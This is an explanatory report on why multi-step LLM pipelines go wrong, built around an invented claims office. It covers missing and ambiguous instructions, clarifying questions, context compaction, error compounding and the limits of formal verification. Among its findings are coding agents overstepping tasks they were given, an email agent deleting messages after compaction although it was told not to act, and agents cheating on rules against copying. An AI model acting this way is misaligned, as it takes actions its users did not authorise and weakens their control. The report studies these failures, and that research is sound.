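The zero in the bottom row is partly a product of the scoring, since an agent can hardly set out to obey a rule that nobody has given it. The 77.5% beside it is more worrying. Agents finished the work as often as they did with complete instructions, so an office that looked only at whether the work was done would see no sign that a rule was missing. (A rule can also go missing later, when a long context or a summary loses it.)

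Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so the last column is an estimate. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This assumes that one answer would restore all the missing information. Even under that assumption, questions would barely help with missing constraints, because agents rarely asked about them.

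Missing information did more damage than vague information in all three categories. Answers would add an estimated 24 points when the goal was missing and less than 7 when it was vague. But agents may find missing information easier to notice. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led Gemini 3 Flash to a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could prompt a question. The date 04/05/2026 looks complete, so its ambiguity may be especially easy to overlook.

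*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine chores in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each of the 69 tasks came in 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and its object and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without human approval. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had touched the wrong thing or done more than the task needed. The last column of the table counts both faults.

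| Harness and model | Acted | Asked | Refused | Stopped without asking | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 38% | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 45% | 0% | 7% | 27% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 11% | 3% | 26% | 32% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 32% | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 46% |

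These percentages are shares of all runs. The study's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted.

Agents did worst when the instruction left the object unclear. When it named the object exactly, 67.9% of their actions were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with 8.6% under the vaguest wording. Agents were almost as likely to act on shared or live systems (64.0% of runs), where mistakes could do more damage, as on contained ones (65.5%). An office would therefore be unwise to assume that a model takes more care over a large payment than a small one.

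The table also shows how much the harness can matter. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues conjecture that this is because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask. They still regard the tendency to ask as mainly a property of the model. Huang and colleagues found more variation between harnesses than between models, but this was largely due to one harness, NullClaw, whose agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the others. Because the two studies disagree, an office needs to measure the combination of model and harness it uses.

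### When is a question worth asking?

One way to choose a question is to work out how much uncertainty its answer is likely to remove. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write it as

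I(G; A | Q, x) = average over A of [H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)]

where G is what the user wants, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the reply.

The claims office's model gave "4 May" a probability of 0.50 and "5 April" 0.45. If we ignore the remaining 0.05 and rescale, the two dates have probabilities of 0.526 and 0.474, and the entropy is 0.998 bits, almost as uncertain as a coin toss. The office could write to the claimant in several ways:

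- "Did you travel in April or in May?" Either reply leaves one date, so the gain is the full 0.998 bits.
- "Did you travel in the spring?" The reply is yes in both cases, so the gain is zero.
- "Please tell us more about the date." If four claimants in five would just write 04/05/2026 again, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.998, or about 0.2 bits.

Information gain measures how much a reply reveals, but to decide whether to ask, the office also needs to know its costs. In the earlier example, a correct date from the model saved £5 and a wrong one cost £45. If a letter to the claimant costs £2 (also an invented figure) and always brings back the right date, asking is worth £3. Filling in a date that has probability q of being right is worth 5q − 45(1 − q), which is more than £3 only if q is above 0.96. At 0.50 the model's guess loses £20 on average, so the office should ask. At 0.98 a guess would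 be worth £4 on average, £1 more than asking.

The threshold for guessing was 90% when the only alternative was to leave the date for an officer. It is higher when asking takes little effort, because asking is a better alternative than leaving the date for an officer.

Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent would ask fewer questions when the user was less available. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs with the waiting user and 124 with the busy one. Asking questions raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one. The busy-user instruction reduced interruptions, but it also suppressed some useful questions.

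### Teaching a model when and what to ask

Simply telling a model to ask doesn't work very well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, using questions about financial tables and reports. When a prompt let the model choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

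Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, still relies on a prompt, but has the model report confidence in its next action and uncertainty about the request separately, where earlier prompts used one number. A single low confidence score could mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear, and only an unclear request calls for a question to the user. Uncertainty about the request is scored from 0 to 1, where 0 means fully specified, 0.5 means that at least one detail is open and 1 means that critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the model must ask. With the taxi claim, a model could report high confidence in how to count 90 days and still report that the date is open.

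Matsnev tested this on five models, using household and shopping tasks, half of which lacked a detail. The models were scored by F1, which is high only if a model asks about most of the incomplete tasks and seldom about the complete ones. On the household tasks, average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. But models using the same threshold asked at very different rates. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 about 11%.

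Reporting two numbers instead of a single score may also lower task success, which averaged 27.0% with the two numbers and 28.6% with the single score across all the benchmarks. Matsnev suggests that assessing the request diverts the model's effort from the task, but the 1.6-point gap is small enough that chance could explain much of it. The improvement in asking did not increase task completion overall. GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions exceeded its actual success rate on every benchmark.

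Training can go further than prompting. Deng and colleagues reward a model according to how much the reply to its question raises the probability of the user's true goal:

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here L is the length of the goal in tokens. If we treat the date as one token and use base-2 logarithms, a reply of "April" raises the probability of the right date from 0.474 to 1, which gives a reward of 1.08 bits. A reply of "May" gives 0.93 bits. Weighted by how likely each reply is, these average 0.998 bits, the expected gain calculated above. In training, the simulated user has to give details only in reply to specific questions, or the model learns that any vague question will be rewarded.

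Deng and colleagues report that, on simulated shop and airline tasks, the trained questioner improved success by 3.7% on average across five agents and added only 0.3 steps per task. In one comparison, the untrained questioner intervened 4.2 times per task, and success fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it intervened 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8%.

Li, Wu and Meng propose CIGAsk, which uses separate rewards for how to ask and when to ask. Like Deng and colleagues' formula, the reward for how to ask compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model does the scoring so that the standard doesn't shift during training. The reward for when to ask depends on whether the question is labeled ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or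 for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear question directly.

One of their examples is close to the claims office's problem. A user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

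After training, Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers. When trained without the reward for when to ask, it asked on only 17.1% and scored 0.736. When trained without the reward for how to ask, it still asked on 76.3%, but its clarifying questions helped less and it scored 0.744.

The trained model also asked for clarification on 26.0% of the clear questions. Only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so in every 1,000 the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. If a tenth of the invented office's 10,000 claims had unclear input, then at the same rates the office would send 873 useful letters a year and 2,340 unnecessary ones, each delaying a payment it could have made at once.

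The gain from the useful letters is also uncertain, because the main experiments simulated the user with a fixed GPT-4o that was given the user's intent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on noisier human replies. A real claimant may take three weeks to answer, or may simply repeat an ambiguous date such as "04/05".

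## How does meaning drift from one step to the next?

A pipeline can lose part of a letter's meaning even when the letter is complete and unambiguous, because most steps read text that an earlier step wrote. In the taxi claim, the step that applied the policy did so correctly, but the summary it read omitted the clinic's condition about sedation.

Meaning can drift when a model builds on its own earlier error, when a step passes on its output without the source, or when a model summarises a summary. It can also drift when software shortens a long record to make room for more work.

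### Measuring a change in meaning

The cheapest measure is embedding distance. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Software compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. But a very small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose the clinic writes again to say that it did not sedate the woman on 4 May. The table uses invented embeddings of three numbers each (real ones have hundreds or thousands).

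| Sentence | Embedding | Similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic did not sedate her on 4 May" | (0.80, 0.58, 0.10) | 1.00 |
| "The clinic did sedate her on 4 May" | (0.80, 0.58, −0.10) | 0.98 |
| "Staff gave her no sedative that day" | (0.60, 0.78, 0.10) | 0.96 |

The second sentence scores higher than the third, even though it reverses the fact that decides the claim and the third preserves it. Any threshold strict enough to reject the reversal would also reject the accurate paraphrase. Embeddings mostly reflect subject and vocabulary, and dropping a "not" doesn't change either very much.

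A judge model can read both texts and score the difference. It has a better chance of noticing the missing "not", but it makes errors of its own. A third method is to list the facts or constraints that must survive and count how many remain. This exposes omissions, but only of listed items. In the experiments below, a model usually decides whether each item remains, so the count also depends on a model's judgment.

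### An early error becomes context

Once a model has written "4 May", it is likely to continue with text that fits that date, such as "77 days" and "within the time limit". A second model that reads this text may carry the error forward or correct it.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested which happens by having models revise one another's answers on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They ran 250 two-model chains and 250 three-model chains, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, which combined embedding similarity to reference facts with a judge model's verdict.

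In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall when a reviser removes a doubtful claim without replacing it, or removes a true one. Between one answer and the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected and 19.4% became less wrong, while 21.3% remained hallucinated and 7.3% got worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were true claims that the next model distorted or needlessly dropped.

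The headline drop from 0.422 to 0.272 is hard to interpret because the order of the models seems to have been fixed. Llama's average over all its answers matches the average for third place to six decimal places, which implies that Llama always went third in the main runs. GPT-5.3 always went first. In a separate test that varied the order, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last and 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last. GPT-5.3's scores in last place were still better (lower) than its first-place average of 0.418, so revision probably helps, but by less than the headline drop suggests.

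Office work further limits a model's ability to correct mistakes. The model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, but it needs a clinic's letter to correct a mistake about what the letter says.

### Handoffs without the source

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a pipeline of three models in which only the first received the source, a technical report on a product. The first model, acting as an engineer, wrote an interpretation of the report. The second, acting as an advertising designer, received only the interpretation and drafted an advertisement. The third, acting as a product manager, received only the draft and polished it.

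The researchers ran the pipeline three times on each of five product reports. GPT-5 compared each finished advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 (full factual agreement) to 10. Scores of 4 to 6 meant the advertisement left out important limits, for example by calling a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. Scores of 7 or 8 meant severe inaccuracies, and 9 or 10 meant fabrication.

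The average scores for the five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. The 15 advertisements contained 61 coded changes of meaning, about four each. Of these, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, 3 were misrepresentations and 2 were fabrications. A check for invented facts alone would have missed nearly all of them.

Advertisements often exaggerate, and nobody told the models to preserve the report's limits, so a claims office should expect a different mix of changes in meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the drift arose because later models could not check the report, but they ran no comparison in which those models could, so we can't tell how much of the drift the missing report caused. Still, if the engineer's interpretation left out the pool, neither of the later models could restore it.

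### Summaries that replace the record

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long task nears that limit, the harness usually asks a model to summarise it, then replaces the original with the summary in the model's input. Developers call this compaction. Information that a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect the summary's errors from the shortened record alone.

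Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows a user's rule after its context is compacted. They told an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

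The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule by making deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing from the summary (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When the user's next message restated the rule, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Restating the rule did not correct every change the summary had made. In one session, for example, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails.

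In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 hand-written constraints into long records of chats, tool use and online research. On average, only 17% survived compaction. GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was still present, and its verdicts were consistent with those of a second model and a human annotator. On the tool-use records, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the records grew towards 100,000. Labelling a constraint as important helped, but on the long tool-use records even the best combination of wording and summariser kept only 38%.

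Real users may fare better. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions, from which a model extracted 269 constraints. Another model judged that 81% of them survived the next compaction, while a judge from a different model family found that 75.5% did. The sessions came from Claude Code, whereas Wang and colleagues tested mainly open models, which may explain part of the gap.

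Summaries also lose some kinds of constraint more often than others. In the real sessions, they lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information needed to continue the task and drop these instructions because the task can continue without them. Wang and colleagues also found that instructions about how to work survived least often.

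A long task may go through many compactions, each summarising the previous summary. Salle and colleagues tested the effect by having agents rebuild existing command-line programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarising prompt included an instruction to keep lasting constraints, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5.

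Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they started.

Task scores, the usual measure of success, showed little of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the record at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. On one benchmark, however, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when the harness compacted at 260,000 tokens or later.

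Some agents keep rewriting their notes between tasks. Lam and colleagues observe that an error in these notes likewise carries into later versions, whereas a bad lookup in a fixed store of documents affects only one answer.

### How quickly errors compound

Suppose a process has n steps, and each step is right with probability p if all the earlier ones were right. Suppose also that any error spoils the final result. The whole is right only if the first step is right, then the second, and so on to the last:

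P(all n steps right) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If each step is independently right 99% of the time, a 20-step chain will be right throughout about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and a 100-step chain about 37% of the time. For all 20 steps to be right 99% of the time, each must be right about 99.95% of the time. The invented office's model has four tasks (extracting, summarising, comparing and recommending), so its overall accuracy of 95% would correspond to about 98.7% on each.

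The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, and the summaries in Salle and colleagues' experiment can help test this. After the first summary, 69% of the rules remained. If each later summary had kept 69% of the rules it received, nearly all the rules would have been gone by the tenth.

| Summary | Rules missing, out of 3 | Rules missing if each summary kept 69% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
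| 10th | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The loss grew more slowly than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the average mixes careful models with careless ones. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Once the careless summarisers have lost their rules, most of the surviving rules belong to models that tend to keep them. (Few runs lasted as long as 30 summaries, so the last row is less reliable.)

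The formula also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier error. Let e be the chance that a step spoils a correct record and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If a share w of records is wrong before a step, the share afterwards is

w(1 − r) + (1 − w)e

The share of wrong records, w, stops changing when w = e/(e + r). If e is 1% and r is 35%, it levels off at 2.8%. The 35% is borrowed loosely from the share of corrected claims in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains. With no repair, 18% of records are wrong after 20 steps, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. A step that isn't given the clinic's letter has almost no chance of restoring the lost condition, so r is close to zero for that kind of error and the original formula is about right.

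### Drift that levels off

There is some evidence that drift levels off in conversations. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers who were shopping or booking flights. They also gave the models an eight-turn rewriting task in which a text had to stay formal while the user kept asking for a more conversational tone.

At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which also received the customer's original goal. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

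D = Σ q(y) × log[q(y)/p(y)]

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y, p(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

The divergence fluctuated around a level specific to each model and did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns, which lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6. Another model, o1, rated how well the replies fitted the customer and the goal on a five-point scale, and the reminders raised these ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points across the models.

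To estimate the levels, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, ΔD = a + bD, and found where it crosses zero, at −a/b. They take a negative b as a sign that something pulls the conversation back. But random noise around a constant level would also produce a negative b, because an unusually high reading is normally followed by a lower one. The result therefore supports the claim that divergence stayed bounded more strongly than the claim that the models corrected themselves. Eight turns is also a short test, and a stable level can still be too far from the goal.

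The full conversation stayed in each model's input, so a reminder repeated an instruction the model could still read. Compaction can remove that instruction, and then a reminder helps only if somebody outside the model still has the original wording.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), prevented errors from accumulating by having a model vote on every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). If a model got each move right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷.

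For every move, the system made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and gave it the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. It discarded any reply that was too long or badly formatted, and kept collecting answers until one led its rivals by a set number of votes. The winning move produced the next position. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

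If votes are independent, each is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When p is 99%, requiring a three-vote lead lets through about one wrong move in 970,000, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the million-step puzzle. Requiring a four-vote lead lets through about one in 96 million and raises that chance to 99%.

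Voting works here because the position contains everything the next call needs and the strategy allows exactly one right move. Correct replies therefore give the same move, and software can count them as votes for it. Voting also requires the model to choose the right move more often than any wrong one.

The date in the taxi claim may fail the last condition, and nobody can tell whether it does. More voting would only make the pipeline's guess more consistent. The model's rescaled probabilities are 0.526 for 4 May and 0.474 for 5 April, so requiring a lead of 50 votes would select 4 May about 99.5% of the time, even if the woman had travelled on 5 April.

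Software also can't compare summaries by counting matching answers, because two good summaries rarely use the same words. Someone would first have to specify which facts every good summary must contain. An office could do that for the date, the fare and the conditions in a clinic's letter, and then vote on each item separately. But for an unusual letter, the office may not know in advance which sentence will matter.

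### Keeping the source attached

If every step receives the original letter along with the earlier model's account of it, a later step can still find a condition that the account omitted and add it back, though it may fail to do so.

In long tasks, a pipeline can preserve the original instructions by keeping them outside the summary of earlier steps. *RECAP* (2026) describes a design in which, after each compaction, the harness keeps the original task prompt and adds the summary and the most recent action with its result. A rule in that prompt stays in the model's input even if the summary omits it. This doesn't protect a rule that the user adds later.

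To handle later rules, Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which the harness appended to each summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints. In two-option questions that tested whether a model followed the constraints, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54% to 93%–96%.

Having the material in the model's input seems to matter. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full record in a file and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores over ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not report whether the file helped agents keep the rules, so the result shows only that agents with access to a source don't necessarily use it well.

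Huang and colleagues object that showing every intermediate text to every later model would use many more tokens. That is a serious problem for an agent with hundreds of thousands of tokens of history, but much less of one for a claim with two short letters. The office could also attach to each extracted field its supporting sentence. The receipt number would then have no sentence beside it, and the summary's claim about the taxi would appear next to the words "on days when we sedate her", though the date would still be ambiguous.

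## Why do probabilistic outputs resist formal guarantees?

A pipeline that keeps the clinic's letter beside the summary gives later steps a chance to restore the lost condition, but no guarantee that any of them will. A formal guarantee would be a mathematical proof that a particular failure cannot happen. It would have this form:

for every input x in X, and every output y that f can produce from x, S(x, y) is true

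X is the set of allowed inputs, f is a mathematical description of the system, and S is the specification. For a language model that reads letters, X contains every letter anyone might send, f can produce almost any text, and for most decisions nobody can write S in full.

### Writing the specification

The claims office would like a proof that "the recommendation is correct", but comparing the output with the two letters on the taxi claim can't show whether the office should pay, because the letters don't settle the date, the receipt or the sedation. The office counted its 500 errors by a looser standard, a careful officer's judgment. That standard works for a sample of claims, although two careful officers may disagree, but it isn't exact enough for a proof.

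The office can state part of its policy exactly:

pay → (0 ≤ days from journey to claim ≤ 90) and (receipt number present) and (clinic's confirmation = yes)

The model's record of the taxi claim satisfies this specification. To catch the missing condition, the office would need a specification such as "the summary means the same as the letter". According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have not yet developed mathematical models that adequately describe tokens and changes of meaning. A programmer can define exactly when two dates are equal, but has no comparable definition of when two sentences mean the same thing.

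### Outputs that are unlikely but possible

At each step, a language model gives every token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice of token more random. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a nonzero probability, and so does every text built from those tokens. Suppose the chance that the model writes an amount above £200 is one in ten million per claim. Over 10,000 claims, the chance of at least one such amount is about one in a thousand. An office might reasonably accept that risk, but it hasn't proved that such an amount will never appear.

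The decoder, the software that picks tokens, can exclude an output by setting the probability of its tokens to zero. This works for properties visible in the text, such as the number of digits in a receipt number. The decoder can't exclude false dates this way, because "4 May 2026" is the same string whether or not the trip took place that day. Some decoders also keep only the most probable tokens at each step, but the tokens they exclude then vary from one output to the next.

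Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, tried to prove properties of a model's whole range of outputs. They used model checking, which explores every state a system can reach, and treated each partial text as a state. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so they kept only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping when the combined probability reached a threshold such as 90% or when they had a set number of tokens. The model Gemma needed three tokens on average to reach 90%. At three per step, ten steps give 59,049 texts, few enough for a program to calculate exactly how likely a given kind of text is among them.

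The calculation is exact only for the texts it keeps. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, ten steps keep 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the program doesn't examine the continuations that make up the other 65%. The result also applies to only one prompt, but the office needs a result that covers every letter.

### What network verifiers can prove

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle each letter has only one output, but the number of possible letters is still a difficulty. Neural-network verifiers handle infinite sets of inputs by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the unit's output is at least 0.5 for every input in the range.

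Ranges become less precise as a calculation goes on. If an output's range is 0.6 wide and the network later subtracts that output from itself, the true answer is always 0, but calculating with ranges alone gives −0.6 to 0.6. Over many layers, this imprecision can prevent a verifier from confirming a property that does hold. Better verifiers track how the numbers depend on one another or split the inputs into smaller ranges, but both methods take time.

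Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers performed in July 2026. The best one settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The problems themselves show how far the field is from a claims office:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
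|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels don't change the label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys stated rules |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same label |

Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The two in the competition had few layers because larger transformers are so hard to verify, and their accuracy was about 60%. A language model with eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is small by current standards but roughly 100,000 times the size of those transformers.

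The competition's language test used a sentence classifier. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence and tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but networks round numbers when they run, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold in practice.

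Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that verification of transformers "still remains at a very early stage". Transformers are hard to bound because they repeatedly multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The researchers tested classifiers of up to six layers that label reviews as positive or negative, to measure how far they could move one word's embedding and still prove that the label would stay the same. Their method proved this for distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. It took an average of about 16 minutes per task for the six-layer model on one collection of reviews. They acknowledge that the region they verify may contain few meaningful words.

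*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* nevertheless predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The theorems on inevitable hallucination don't rule this out, since a model that gets some facts wrong can still satisfy a narrow property. But a model can also be consistently wrong. If a claimant writes 04/05/2026 to mean 5 April, a model that reads it as 4 May however she words her letter would still pass a test of robustness to rewording.

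### Repeatability and correctness

Offices sometimes set the temperature to 0, hoping to get the same output every time. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, tested this with two small models by sending each prompt 20 or 30 times. The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
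|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, through an online service | 0.240 | 0.987 |
| llama3.1-8b, on a local machine | 0.093 | 0.987 |

The score is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.05 over 20 runs or 0.033 over 30. The score of 0.240 means about five distinct answers in 20 runs, or seven in 30. Nicholson describes this as different outputs about a quarter of the time, but the measure can't show that, because one answer may account for most of the runs. The measure also counts any change of wording as a new answer, so "the fare was £46" and "she paid £46" would be two. The score shows that outputs varied at temperature 0, but not how often a decision would have changed.

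The variation arises partly because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the changing order mainly to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up long sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy. The difference rarely matters, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. The lab also found that repeating the same multiplication on the same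 data gives identical results, and that a common explanation, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, plays no part in the normal running of a language model.

The lab's remedy is batch-invariant computation, which adds up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. It required new versions of normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums. Course slides from UNC Charlotte report the lab's test on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 gave 80 different outputs before the change and identical outputs after it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method.

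A fixed order can leave processors idle when the batch is small, and a different chip or software version may still change the result. Batching doesn't explain all the variation in Nicholson's results, because the local model handled one request at a time, with fixed random seeds, and still gave about two or three distinct answers per prompt. Nicholson did not isolate the cause.

Repeatability helps an officer reconstruct how the office reached a decision, but it doesn't make the decision right. With perfectly repeatable arithmetic and a temperature of 0, the office's model will write "4 May" every time, right or wrong, because that date has a slightly higher probability than "5 April". At a higher temperature, "5 April" would also appear, and someone comparing the runs might notice that the model had no good basis for choosing between them.

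### How much testing can show

Testing doesn't require a mathematical description of the network, because the office only has to run the model and count its errors. Suppose it tests n independent claims and finds no wrong recommendations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

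When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 claims without an error, the office can put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free claims, or 30 years of work at the office's present rate. If one claim had an error, it would take about 474,000. An officer would also have to judge every claim correctly, because an error that nobody notices counts as a success.

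*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million without one. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three per million miles. The paper also notes that its inference could fail if other motorists started driving more aggressively around such cars.

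The 3/n rule is valid only if future cases resemble the tested ones and the system stays the same. Suppose the office has established its bound of 1 in 100,000, and then a tenth of its letters start coming from clinics that use an unfamiliar layout. If the model gets 1% of those wrong, the overall failure rate will be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the bound. Testing on repeated letters from the same few clinics also gives the office less evidence than testing on the same number of independent letters.

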